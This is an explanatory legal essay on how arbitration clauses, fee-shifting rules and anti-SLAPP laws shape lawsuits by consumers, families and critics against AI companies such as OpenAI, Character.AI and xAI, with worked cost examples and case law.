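Arguments over whether a dispute belongs in arbitration can take up much of the time that arbitration is supposed to save, as they did in Jeffery Battle's case against Microsoft. Arbitration is also private, and Character.AI's terms make proceedings confidential, so if an arbitrator finds that a chatbot's design injured a child, other families may never learn of the finding.

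Another objection is that the company picks the arbitration provider and brings it repeat business. Consumers have sued the AAA, accusing it of monopolising consumer arbitration. The AAA responded that the consumers are trying to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into, according to Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed*.

### Mass arbitration

Companies agreed to pay most of the arbitration fees partly because courts might otherwise have found the clauses unfair. Claimants' lawyers now use that promise to put pressure on the companies. They advertise for clients with the same complaint, as the lawyers recruiting Microsoft 365 subscribers are doing, and sign up thousands. They send the company whatever notices its terms require, wait out any negotiation period, and then file a separate demand for each client. The client's share of each filing fee is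 small, and the lawyers usually cover it. The company owes a much larger share on every demand before any arbitrator has considered whether the claims have merit.

DoorDash, the food delivery company, faced 5,010 arbitration demands from couriers who said it had wrongly classified them as contractors. It owed $1,900 in fees for each demand, or about $9.5 million in total. It refused to pay and asked to resolve the claims through a class settlement. In February 2020 Judge William Alsup ordered it to arbitrate, writing, "This hypocrisy will not be blessed". Amazon faced more than 75,000 arbitration demands over recordings by its Alexa voice assistant. In 2021 it dropped arbitration from its terms and let customers sue in court.

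At DoorDash's rate, 10,000 demands would cost a company $19 million in fees. If each claimant has lost $50, the claims are worth $500,000 together, but the company would save money by paying every claimant $1,000, even if it were certain to win every case. Companies call this extortion, and the pressure works equally well for weak claims. But the companies chose to require individual arbitration, and the fees are a problem for them only when many customers use it.

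Arbitration providers have since changed their fees. Under the AAA's January 2024 schedule, a company pays a flat $8,125 to open a mass filing, or 81 cents per demand if there are 10,000. Further fees are due as cases go on to arbitrators. The company can now contest the filing early without first paying millions, so claimants' lawyers have much less leverage.

Companies have also rewritten their terms. If 25 or more claimants with the same or similar lawyers file similar demands within 90 days, OpenAI's terms group them into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator, one hearing and one set of fees. Ten thousand demands would become 200 batches, and if the fee were $1,900 per batch instead of $1,900 per demand, the bill would fall from $19 million to $380,000. OpenAI's terms also let either side insist on an individual settlement conference before filing, so a lawyer with 10,000 clients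 might have to attend 10,000 conferences. Character.AI's terms use test cases, known as bellwethers, once there are 75 claimants.

Courts may refuse to enforce such rules. Verizon's terms allowed only ten cases at a time, and in *MacClelland v. Cellco Partnership* (2022) a federal judge in California calculated that resolving 2,712 claimants' cases might take 156 years. Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, moved their disputes to a new provider whose rules let an arbitrator apply the results of a few test cases to everyone else, including people who had no chance to take part in them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, refused to enforce that arrangement in *Heckman v. Live Nation* (2024). OpenAI's batches look less vulnerable to challenge because every claimant has a place in a hearing. Character.AI's test cases will be more vulnerable if their results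 bind other claimants or if those claimants have to wait years for their turn.

Some companies don't pay their arbitration fees. In 2024 another federal appeals court declined to make Samsung pay about $4 million in fees for some 35,000 people with claims under Illinois's biometric privacy law. Under California's stricter law, a company that wilfully withholds the fees can lose its right to arbitrate.

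### Whether the user agreed at all

A company cannot enforce an arbitration clause against a user who never accepted it. Courts look for reasonably clear notice of the terms and an action that shows agreement. As Frankfurt Kurnit explains, a link at the foot of a page is the weakest way to get a user's agreement, and a box the user must tick is much stronger. Many companies use something in between, a notice near the sign-up button, because extra steps put customers off.

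xAI has lost two rulings because of that choice. In *Skaggs v. X.AI* (August 2026), a Grok user accused the company of disclosing private information, and xAI tried to move the case to Texas under its terms. Eric Goldman's blog post *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed* describes the sign-up page, which had small grey and white text on black, below a sign-in line for existing users. The judge held that a new user would probably stop reading at that line.

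Devin Rose's case concerned the same page and an arbitration clause. He had paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok, the paid version, and says xAI renewed it for three more months because he could not work out how to cancel. On 22 October 2026 Judge Noël Wise refused to compel arbitration, adopting the reasoning in *Skaggs*. Rose lost about $90, so his claim is hardly worth bringing unless he can represent other subscribers. xAI can make the clause binding on future users by adding a tick box.

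Companies also change their terms after people sign up. In a case over Grok's sexualised images, xAI argues that three users of the social network X accepted new terms by clicking "Got it" and continuing to use their accounts. One joined in 2009, when X's terms did not bind users to later versions, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026). In August 2026 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a rent-payment site's arbitration clause because the site could change its terms at any time without telling users. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice of changes that seriously disadvantage users, which probably protects it from that argument.

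An arbitration clause may not help a company that isn't party to the contract. ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, alleging that it had forced OpenAI to use only its cloud computing. Riley (2025) reports in *Microsoft Seeks To Exit ChatGPT Users' OpenAI Antitrust Suit* that Microsoft accused them of trying to avoid OpenAI's arbitration clause. The judge refused to send the claims to arbitration but dismissed the antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

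### Children

A child can usually cancel a contract, but may have to ask an arbitrator to accept the cancellation. In December 2024, two mothers sued Character.AI in a Texas federal court on behalf of a 17-year-old boy and an 11-year-old girl. In *Testimony of A.F* (2025), one of the mothers, A.F., told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbots had encouraged her son to harm himself and that he was living in a residential treatment centre.

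Character.AI's motion to compel arbitration, which one of the mothers attached to her testimony, relied on a box that her son had ticked in July 2023 and a button that the girl in the case had pressed a year later. The company argued that the arbitrator should consider the defence that the children were minors, because the parents were cancelling the whole contract and had not singled out the delegation clause. It also argued that the children could not cancel the contract while still enjoying its benefits. To show that the boy wanted to keep the contract, it quoted a passage from the mothers' complaint that described his compulsion to use the app, where they wrote that he would return to it "the first chance he gets".

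No judge ruled on those arguments. MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025) reports that the parents agreed to let an arbitrator decide whether the clause was enforceable, but complained that the defendants had left them "no practical choice". A company that loses a motion to compel arbitration can appeal at once, and the case against it stops during the appeal. A.F. testified that Character.AI had threatened her family with years of appeals, relied on a contract capping its liability at $100, and then refused to take part in the arbitration. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle a case over a Florida boy's suicide. According to Terms.Law, related cases in Texas, Colorado and New York also settled.

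Rulings against other technology companies suggest that the parents might have lost. In one California case, a minor had cancelled "all contracts", but the judge left the matter to the arbitrator because the minor had not challenged the delegation clause separately. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (2025) contrasts this with a state case in which a minor had cancelled "any" contract, so the exact wording of a cancellation letter can matter. Federal judges in California also sent children's privacy claims against Roblox and Roku to arbitration in 2026. *Click, Agree, and Your Kids Are Bound* (2026) reports that in the Roku case the parents had accepted the terms and the children had signed nothing.

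### People outside the contract

Someone who has never accepted a company's terms can normally sue it in court. One example is the fourth plaintiff in the Grok images case, who isn't alleged to use X and says her father used Grok to make sexual images of her as a child.

A victim who has an account is in a weaker position. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over sexualised images that Grok made of her. She told Fortune (2026) that X's terms were irrelevant because her claim had nothing to do with her use of the platform. xAI sued her in Texas, arguing that she broke its terms by suing in New York, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

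Writers and artists whose work a developer used in training also have no contract with it, unless they use its products. OpenAI's clause covers any claim relating to its services, including claims that arose before the terms existed, so OpenAI could argue that a novelist with a ChatGPT account must arbitrate. Job applicants usually have no agreement with the vendor that scored them, but employers can ask them to sign an arbitration agreement. OpenAI has one for its own applicants, and it includes a class waiver.

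Bereaved relatives may have two claims, and they may have to arbitrate one but not the other. The first is the claim the dead person could have brought, which an arbitration agreement usually covers. The second is for the family's own loss. The Texas Supreme Court held in *In re Labatt Food Service* (2009) that relatives must arbitrate this claim too if the dead person had agreed to arbitrate, but California courts have often let relatives take it to court. The question also arises for apps without AI. Law360's *Grindr Says Arbitration Order In Teen Death Suit Was Proper* reports that the estate of a 16-year-old girl is challenging an order to arbitrate its claims against the dating platform Grindr, through which a man allegedly lured her to his home before she was killed.

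### European consumers

European law is much stricter about these clauses. Under a 1993 EU directive, a standard term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the company's favour. The directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes compulsory arbitration outside schemes provided for by law. A company cannot remove this protection by choosing the law of a non-EU country if the contract is closely connected with a member state. In *Mostaza Claro* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice held that a national court must cancel an award based on an unfair arbitration clause even if the consumer did not object during the arbitration.

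In Britain, a clause requiring a consumer to arbitrate a claim of £5,000 or less is automatically unfair. For larger claims, the clause must pass the general fairness test. In *Payward v. Chechetkin* (2023), the High Court in London refused to enforce a California arbitrator's award in favour of the cryptocurrency exchange Kraken. The customer had lost more than £600,000 on the exchange. British and EU users of ChatGPT or Character.AI therefore have a good chance of getting into court, but the loser-pays rule may still deter a user who sues alone over a small sum.

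## Making the loser pay the claimant's lawyer

Under one-way fee shifting, a defendant that loses pays the claimant's lawyer as well as its own. If the claimant loses, each side normally pays its own lawyer. This deters claimants less than the ordinary loser-pays rule, under which they also risk having to pay the defendant's lawyer. A person with a good but small claim can then look for a lawyer who expects to collect the fee from the company.

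American judges generally need a statute before they can order the loser to pay the winner's lawyer. In *Alyeska Pipeline v. Wilderness Society* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to let federal courts do so on their own authority, and a year later Congress passed a fee law for civil rights cases. That law lets a court award a fee to the "prevailing party", which could be either side. A winning claimant ordinarily gets a fee, but under *Christiansburg Garment v. EEOC* (1978) a winning defendant gets one only if the claim was frivolous, unreasonable or groundless.

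Many other statutes have similar rules. These federal examples could all apply to disputes about AI.

| Law | A dispute about AI it could cover | Fee for a winning claimant | When a losing claimant may owe the defendant's fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil rights laws | Hiring software that screens out applicants by race | The court may award it, and normally does | The claim was frivolous, unreasonable or groundless |
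| Fair Credit Reporting Act | A tenant-screening report that confuses two people | The court must award it | The claimant filed papers in bad faith or to harass |
| Fair Debt Collection Practices Act | A debt collector's chatbot that makes illegal threats | The court must award it | The claimant sued in bad faith and to harass |
| Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act | A device whose AI features fall short of its written warranty | The court may award it | The Act does not provide for this |

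The federal age discrimination law, which job applicants are using against Workday, also makes a losing defendant pay the claimant's lawyer. But a losing claimant can still owe the defendant's smaller costs, such as transcripts. Olivea Marx, who lost a case against a debt collector, was ordered to pay $4,543 in such costs, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 2013.

### How a court sets the fee

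The court calculates the fee by multiplying the hours the lawyer reasonably spent by a reasonable hourly rate. If a lawyer reasonably spends 150 hours on a case, and comparable local lawyers charge $400 an hour, the fee is $60,000. The lawyer submits time records, and the defendant can challenge any entry. Under *Hensley v. Eckerhart* (1983), the judge leaves out wasted hours and time spent on unrelated claims that failed, and can reduce the fee further if the claimant won only a small part of what they sought. A charity's lawyers get the market rate too, even if they charge their clients nothing.

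The fee the loser pays often excludes the cost of expert witnesses, which matters a great deal in AI cases. In 1991 the Supreme Court held that a "reasonable attorney's fee" in a civil rights case did not cover experts. Congress then added expert fees to the employment discrimination statute, so a job applicant who proves that hiring software discriminated by race can recover the cost of the expert who tested it. The credit reporting and debt collection laws do not include expert fees. A tenant who needs a $30,000 expert to prove a $5,000 claim under the credit reporting law will therefore probably lose money even after winning.

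### The same claim under three rules

Suppose a claim is worth $5,000 and has a 60% chance of success, and taking it to trial costs each side $60,000. For simplicity, assume the court awards the winner's fees in full.

| Rule | Claimant's result after a win | Claimant's result after a loss | Claimant's expected result | Chance of winning needed to break even | Company's expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
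| Each side pays its own lawyer | −$55,000 | −$60,000 | −$57,000 | None is high enough | $63,000 |
| Loser pays | +$5,000 | −$120,000 | −$45,000 | 96% | $75,000 |
| One-way fee shifting | +$5,000 | −$60,000 | −$21,000 | About 92% | $99,000 |

The break-even chance under one-way shifting follows from what the claimant stands to gain and lose. With p for the chance of winning, D for the award and C for the claimant's costs, a win brings D and a loss costs C. The claimant breaks even when

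p × D = (1 − p) × C, which gives p = C ÷ (D + C)

Here that is 60,000 ÷ 65,000, or about 92%. One-way shifting is the best of the three rules for this claimant, but the claim still loses money on average.

A contingency-fee lawyer can take over that risk but then faces the same problem. A firm that took ten such cases to trial would do $600,000 of work, win about six of them and collect $360,000 in fees. To cover its work on the cases it lost, the firm would need courts to award $100,000 for each win. The Supreme Court ruled out such premiums under the usual federal fee statutes in *City of Burlington v. Dague* (1992). It reasoned that a difficult case already earns a higher fee because it takes more hours and more expensive lawyers, and that paying extra for risk would encourage weaker claims.

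Lawyers still take some of these cases. The $400 hourly rate includes profit, so a firm whose actual cost was $36,000 per case would break even. Most cases also settle before either side has spent $60,000. California courts can add a premium for risk under state fee laws, possibly including the fee clause in SB 243, the state's companion chatbot law.

The last column helps explain the settlements. Going to trial would cost the company an expected $99,000 under one-way shifting, compared with $63,000 if each side paid its own lawyer. The company therefore has a strong reason to settle early if it believes the claimant's lawyer would go to trial.

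### Who counts as having won

A claimant can get everything they wanted from a lawsuit and still not recover their lawyer's fees. In *Buckhannon v. West Virginia* (2001), a care-home operator challenged a state rule, and the legislature repealed it while the case was pending. The Supreme Court held that the operator hadn't prevailed, because no court had ordered the change. The decision rejected the catalyst theory, under which some lower courts had awarded fees to claimants whose lawsuits prompted the defendant to change course.

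The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025). Virginia had suspended the licences of drivers who didn't pay court fines. Some sued and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. Before trial, the state repealed the law and reinstated the licences. The Court held by seven to two that the drivers were not entitled to lawyers' fees, because a preliminary injunction rests only on a prediction of who is likely to win. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *Civil Rights Attorney's Fees Awards Act of 1976* (2025), notes that the decision went against unanimous precedent in the federal appeals courts.

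Suppose a state agency uses a scoring program to cut disabled people's home care. The recipients sue, a judge temporarily blocks the program, and the agency abandons it a month before trial. The recipients keep their care, but their lawyers get nothing from the agency for perhaps two years of work. A claim for damages is a safer way to recover lawyers' fees, because the defendant cannot end it just by switching off the software. Even an award of one dollar can make the claimant the winner, although the court may then award very little in fees.

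In *Lackey*, the Court said the worry that governments would drop policies to avoid paying fees was speculative, and that Congress could change the rule. Catherine Albiston and Laura Beth Nielsen found some evidence for the worry when they surveyed 221 public-interest organisations for a 2007 article on the effects of *Buckhannon*. Some organisations reported that defendants were giving in strategically, and that it had become harder to settle cases and to find lawyers for them. These self-reports are better evidence of how advocates experienced the decision than of how many cases it prevented. California's courts still accept the catalyst theory under state law.

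Claimants who use an older law to enforce a new AI rule may not get their lawyer's fees paid if they prove a violation but recover nothing. New York requires companies to disclose when they use personal data to set prices, but the law does not expressly let individuals sue. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Class Action Risks from New AI and Consumer Protection Laws* suggests that they might sue under the state's general consumer statute instead, which allows fees for a winning claimant. But they would need a remedy to win. The firm compares a California case about misleading discounts at the department store Kohl's, where the claims failed because no acceptable way of calculating the refund would have given the claimants any money.

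### How a settlement offer can erase the fee

A defendant can offer to settle on condition that the claimant gives up the lawyer's fee. In *Evans v. Jeff D.* (1986), a legal aid lawyer represented children with mental and emotional disabilities in Idaho. Shortly before trial, the state offered almost everything the children had sought if the lawyer waived his fee. He accepted because he believed he owed it to the children, then asked the court for the fee anyway. The Supreme Court held that the law allows such offers.

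A company could do the same to the claimant with $5,000 at stake by offering the full $5,000 but nothing for the lawyer's fee. The claimant should accept, and the lawyer has to advise accepting, even after doing $30,000 of work. Lawyers can protect themselves in their contracts with clients, but a client who agreed to cover a waived fee might owe more than the settlement was worth.

Rule 68 of the federal court rules puts pressure on claimants to accept formal offers, because a claimant who rejects one and does no better at trial has to pay the costs that arose after it. In *Marek v. Chesny* (1985), the father of a man whom police had shot dead turned down $100,000, including lawyers' fees. A jury awarded him $60,000. With the $32,000 of fees and costs from before the offer, his total was $92,000, less than the offer. He could not recover about $139,700 for work done after the offer, because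 the civil rights law counts lawyers' fees as part of "costs".

The credit reporting and debt collection laws list the lawyer's fee separately from costs, so rejecting an offer does not automatically cancel the fee. But a judge may still reduce the fee if the work done after a generous offer achieved very little.

### What happens when the rule changes

From 1980 to 1985, Florida required the loser of a medical malpractice case to pay the winner's lawyer. Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, compared claims under that rule with claims for which each side paid its own lawyer. Under the loser-pays rule, patients won more often at trial and received larger awards and settlements.

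Patients could have done better on average just because the rule scared off people with weak claims, even if it made no given claim more valuable. Helland and Yoon (2014) re-examined the data to address this problem. The published version of their study, *Estimating the Effects of the English Rule*, calculated upper and lower limits for the effect, depending on which claims the rule had removed, and found that both the mean and the median settlement rose.

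The Florida results suggest that loser-pays makes strong claims more valuable. They are weaker evidence about someone with $5,000 at stake, because malpractice claims tend to be large and Florida's rule exposed most losing patients to the other side's fees. Florida's doctors campaigned for the rule but later supported its repeal, because they found that losing patients often couldn't pay, while doctors who lost had to pay the patients' lawyers in full.

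Alaska has a milder version, in which a defendant who wins at trial usually recovers 30% of its reasonable legal fees ($18,000 in the example above). Injury and similar claims made up about 5% of civil cases in Alaska, half the national average, but this doesn't show the rule's effect, because Alaska differs from other states in many other ways. A 1995 study by the Alaska Judicial Council, based on court records and interviews with lawyers, found that the rule seldom played a large part in litigation. Lawyers said it mainly discouraged people of moderate means, because the poor had little that a winning defendant could take and the rich could afford the risk.

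The American evidence on one-way fee shifting consists mostly of counts of lawsuits. WebRecon, a company that tracks consumer litigation for debt collectors, recorded more than 10,000 lawsuits a year under the debt collection law in the early 2010s, and about 5,000 a year under the credit reporting law by 2020. Either figure is many times the number of consumer arbitrations that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau counted, so people clearly use these two laws in court. But both laws also offer up to $1,000 without proof of loss, so the counts cannot show how much of the litigation is due to fee shifting. They also do not show how many of the claims had merit.

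England is a better test. In April 2013 it largely stopped making losing claimants in personal injury cases pay the defendant's legal costs, while winning claimants could still recover their own. Claimants lose this protection if the court finds them fundamentally dishonest, and they may have to give up some of their award if they turn down a good settlement offer. The government unit that registers injury claims recorded about 1.05 million in 2012–13 and about 980,000 in 2016–17.

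Claims did not surge after the protection was introduced. But the same reform made claims less attractive by stopping winning claimants from charging defendants for their lawyers' success fees and for insurance against losing, so it is impossible to tell from the totals how much each change affected the number of claims. The protection would cover a British family suing over a psychiatric injury that a chatbot caused, but not someone whose only complaint is that a developer misused their data.

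### When the fee is larger than the award

Critics object that fee shifting can pay the lawyer far more than the client. In *City of Riverside v. Rivera* (1986), eight people sued after police without a warrant used tear gas to break up a party. They won $33,350, and the judge awarded their lawyers $245,456. The Supreme Court upheld the fee by five votes to four. Justice Rehnquist argued in dissent that the fee was unreasonable because no reasonable client would spend that much to recover so little.

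People don't bring a $5,000 claim that takes $60,000 of legal work because they wouldn't spend their own money that way. If courts limited the fee to a third of the award, the lawyer would receive about $1,700 for that work, and nobody would take the case. The defendant also has a lot of control over the bill. It adds to the claimant's lawyer's hours if it contests every document request, and it can usually limit the fee by making a decent offer early.

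Goldberg and Hansen's worry that companies will pay off trivial claims to avoid legal costs is harder to answer, because defending any case is expensive. But fee shifting adds much less pressure to settle when the claim is weak. In the example, the company's expected payment towards the claimant's lawyer is $36,000 if it has a 60% chance of losing, but only $6,000 if the chance is 10%. Its own $60,000 defence bill gives it a reason to settle with or without fee shifting.

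Judges can also refuse a fee when the claimant wins only a token sum. The claimants in *Farrar v. Hobby* (1992) asked for $17 million and won one dollar. The trial judge awarded their lawyers $280,000, but the Supreme Court held that the lawyers should get nothing.

### Claims large enough to need no fee shifting

Fee-shifting laws don't usually cover negligence or product liability, the main claims in lawsuits over deaths that families blame on chatbots. These families can still find lawyers, because a share of the damages may be enough to pay them. If a death claim is worth $6 million and the lawyer takes a third, a win earns the lawyer $2 million. A case that costs the lawyer $1 million is then worth taking if the chance of winning is above 50%. Edelson (2026), the law firm that represents Adam Raine's parents, advertises that it works "on a full contingency basis" and that clients pay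 nothing unless it wins.

The first of these cases to test the law was Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI, filed in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The judge let her product liability claims go ahead because they concerned the chatbot's design, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). The judge was also not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. Those rulings made it much more likely that a jury would hear the case.

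Garcia's Florida case is one of five that Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The agreement also included Character.AI's two founders, according to Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST reports that the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) found no specific terms in any of the filings, so other families and their lawyers cannot use the settlements to judge what a similar claim is worth.

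The cases against OpenAI are still going on. OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit by saying that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused his death (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). In November 2025, two organisations filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager. Fortune (2025) reports that four of the seven had died by suicide. The five who died, including Adam, were aged 16 to 48.

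California has brought these lawsuits together before one judge. Unlike in a class action, each family keeps its own claim and would receive its own award, but the families share the work of obtaining documents, questioning witnesses and arguing about the law. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), dated 3 February, coordinated twelve cases. Most of the claimants had asked for this and OpenAI supported it. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing for the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after months of conversations with ChatGPT. The order froze most of the proceedings until a new judge took over, which set back the Raines, who had sued first.

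According to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member committee in August to run the claimants' side. He also warned them against duplicating work. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced suits over the death of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, and on behalf of two adults who say ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. By 1 December there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

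If sharing the work cut the cost of the $6 million claim from $1 million to $250,000, the lawyer would need only a 12.5% chance of winning to make the case worth taking. That lower threshold may be necessary because the law is unsettled. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and strict product liability applies only to products. If the court agrees, the families will have to prove that the company was careless, which is usually harder than proving that a product was defective.

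OpenAI also faces related lawsuits in federal court. In April 2026 a judge there refused to pause a second case over the Adams killing while the state proceedings continued, the Daily Journal reports. The same month, families of seven people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, sued the company for failing to warn police about the shooter. People who were at the school filed 30 more complaints in September, according to *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

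*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, ten months after the Raines did, and that eight more attorneys general followed in October. Contingency lawyers sued before the states did because these claims involve deaths and very serious injuries. A teenager who had a few bad weeks after talking to the same chatbot could point to the same design faults, but a lawyer's one-third share of a few thousand dollars in damages wouldn't pay for one expert witness.

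## Early dismissal with fees: anti-SLAPP laws

One-way fee shifting helps people who sue AI companies, but a company's critics may need help when the company sues them. A SLAPP, short for "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a lawsuit meant to silence public criticism. The company does not have to win, because defending the case is expensive even if the critic wins.

Suppose an AI company sues a researcher for $5 million over a blog post that says its chatbot is unsafe for children. The post is accurate, and she would probably win at trial. But if her defence costs $60,000 and each side pays its own lawyer, winning would leave her $60,000 poorer, while deleting the post would cost her nothing. Other researchers who hear about the case may decide not to publish. According to a paper from the Federalist Society, an American conservative legal group, SLAPPs have silenced both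 their targets and others in the community even when the plaintiffs lost. The loser-pays rule would help her only at the end of the case, after she had found the money to defend herself for a year or two.

Anti-SLAPP laws are meant to end such cases before the costs build up. The Wyoming Legislature (2026) counted 39 states with such laws as of April 2026.

### California's procedure

California passed its law in 1992, and many other states have copied parts of it. The person being sued files a special motion to strike, normally within 60 days of receiving the complaint. Filing it pauses discovery, so the company can't demand the researcher's emails or question her under oath while the motion is pending, unless the judge finds good reason to allow a particular request.

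The researcher must first show that the claim arises from protected activity. Protected activity includes complaints to a government body and public statements on an issue of public interest, so her blog post should qualify. She does not have to prove that the company sued to silence her, which would be difficult.

The company must then show a probability of winning. California's courts require only "minimal merit" for this, not better than even odds. The claim must be legally valid and have enough evidence for a jury to accept it. *Anti-SLAPP Statutes* (Institute for Free Speech, 2025) describes the claimant's task under such laws as showing that the case merits consideration in court. The judge doesn't decide which witnesses to believe. In a defamation case, the company would need evidence that the post was false. If it counts as a public figure, as a large developer probably would, it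 would also need evidence that she knew the post was false or seriously doubted it. If the company falls short, the judge strikes the claim.

A critic who wins an anti-SLAPP motion is entitled to her lawyer's fees. The company can recover its own only if her motion was frivolous or she filed it just to cause delay. *California courts highlight attorneys fees*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, describes a case in which an appeals court awarded fees even though the lawyer had worked for free. The ACLU and others argue that automatic fee awards allow more lawyers to represent people with little money.

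Winning an early dismissal can still be expensive. Maury Blackman, a former technology executive, sued the journalist Jack Poulson, the newsletter platform Substack and a nonprofit called Tech Inquiry over reports of an arrest whose records a court had sealed. A San Francisco judge struck the complaint in February 2025, and the three defendants then asked for about $735,000 in fees and costs. A critic could not have mounted that defence without a lawyer willing to wait for payment.

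In state court, either side can appeal the ruling at once. If the judge refused to strike the claims, they stay on hold during the appeal. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Cobern, Handal and Bogorad, 2026) quotes the California Supreme Court's explanation that people have a "right not to be dragged through the courts" for exercising their constitutional rights. The rule also lets a defendant with a weak motion delay a good claim by a year or more.

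### The American model act and the European directive

The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model statutes for American states, finished the Uniform Public Expression Protection Act (UPEPA) in 2020. In March 2026, South Dakota became the sixteenth state to adopt it, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Latest developments*. Benesch's *Michigan's Long-Awaited Anti-SLAPP Law* (2026) reports that Michigan's version took effect the same month.

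The model act was partly meant to avoid a constitutional problem. The supreme courts of Washington and Minnesota had struck down their states' earlier laws because those laws made judges weigh disputed evidence, which is a jury's job. Under UPEPA, the claimant must produce evidence for each essential part of the claim, but the judge does not decide whose evidence is better. Both states have since adopted a version of UPEPA.

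The European Union's Directive 2024/1069 protects people and organisations sued over their "public participation", according to eucrim's *Anti-SLAPP Directive Published*. The directive leaves much more to national law than UPEPA does.

| | California | UPEPA | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases covered | Claims over speech on public issues or appeals to government | Similar | Civil and commercial claims over public participation, if they have a cross-border element |
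| When the judge ends the case early | The claim lacks minimal merit | The claimant lacks evidence on an essential point, or the claim fails in law | The claim is manifestly unfounded |
| Evidence gathering during the motion | Frozen, with exceptions | Frozen, with exceptions | National law decides |
| Critic's legal fees | The claimant must pay them | The claimant must pay them | The court can make the claimant pay them if the lawsuit was abusive |
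| Critic's appeal if the judge refuses to end the case | Immediate in state court | Immediate | National law decides |

European critics of American AI companies have some protection against abusive lawsuits that Californians do not need. If a company wins an abusive case outside the EU, courts in the critic's country must refuse to enforce the judgment. The critic can also sue the company in that country for the damage and costs of the foreign case. In cases within the EU, a court can order the claimant to put up money in advance for the critic's costs.

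Member states had until 7 May 2026 to write the directive into national law. It binds 26 states, because Denmark has an opt-out. *Status of the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions at the 7 May 2026 Deadline* (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) reports that seven of them had final laws by then: Cyprus, France, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Slovenia and Sweden. On 15 July the European Commission opened proceedings against 14 states that had not reported complete measures, according to EAPIL's *Commission Opens Infringement Proceedings Over Anti-SLAPP Directive Transposition* (2026). These include Germany, Italy, Spain and Ireland. Several American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. At most 12 states had therefore fully transposed the directive by mid-July.

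Some governments did only the minimum the directive requires, or less. *Challenges in the Anti-SLAPP Directive Transpositions* (van Houtert and Pasqua, 2026) found that Sweden had limited its law to cross-border cases, while Lithuania and Slovenia had included domestic ones. The Dutch and Romanian drafts relied on existing rules for early dismissal and left out the new right to sue at home over a foreign SLAPP. National laws generally exclude criminal cases, so in a country where defamation is a crime, a company could file a criminal complaint instead.

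A case meets the cross-border requirement unless both sides are based in the court's country and everything else relevant is there too. If an American developer sues a Dutch journalist in Amsterdam, the directive applies. If the developer's Dutch subsidiary sues her there over an article about its Dutch business, the directive may not apply. Press-freedom groups quoted by IPI want governments to cover domestic cases as well.

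### What the counts show

The Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe, a campaign network, has documented 1,303 SLAPPs since 2010, including 167 filed in 2024, according to AEJ's *2025 Report*. The Council of Europe's *SLAPPs and other Legal Threats Against Academics* breaks down the 1,049 cases up to 2023. Businesses brought 42.5% of them and politicians 35.5%. About 22% were criminal cases, and 9.4% were cross-border.

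If that last figure is close to right, a country whose law covers only cross-border cases will miss most SLAPPs, though the coalition may define "cross-border" more narrowly than the directive does. The coalition also decides which lawsuits count as abusive, and many targets who gave in to a threatening letter will never have contacted it, so its totals are a better guide to who sues critics than to how often critics are sued.

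Parties in California filed 2,051 anti-SLAPP motions from fiscal year 2010 through 2014, or about 410 a year, according to Law360's *California's Anti-SLAPP Law Is Not Systematically Abused* (2016). That was about 0.04% of civil filings. The figures do not include how many motions succeeded. Watt (2018), in *California civil litigators are SLAPP-happy*, counted 220 appellate opinions between May 2017 and July 2018. The appeals courts fully upheld the trial judge in 152 and fully reversed in 38. If lawyers were still filing about 410 motions a year, more than two in five led to an appellate opinion, which would mean that appeals often delayed the final decision.

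Studies of these laws' effects have mostly looked at companies' behaviour. Chen, Ke and Kuang (2026), in *Silencing Pollution*, compared American firms before and after states adopted anti-SLAPP laws between 1990 and 2019, and found that the laws reduced toxic emissions without reducing economic activity. Guernsey, Serfling and Yan (2026), in *When Speaking Freely Pays*, found that the laws lowered firms' cost of equity, the return that shareholders demand. Both results are consistent with critics speaking more freely when lawsuits are less of a threat, but they are indirect evidence about the number of lawsuits. Schaufele (2022), in *Chilling Effects from Anti-SLAPP Laws*, is more sceptical. He applied a standard economic model of frivolous lawsuits to SLAPPs and concluded that their economic implications are narrower than people often suggest.

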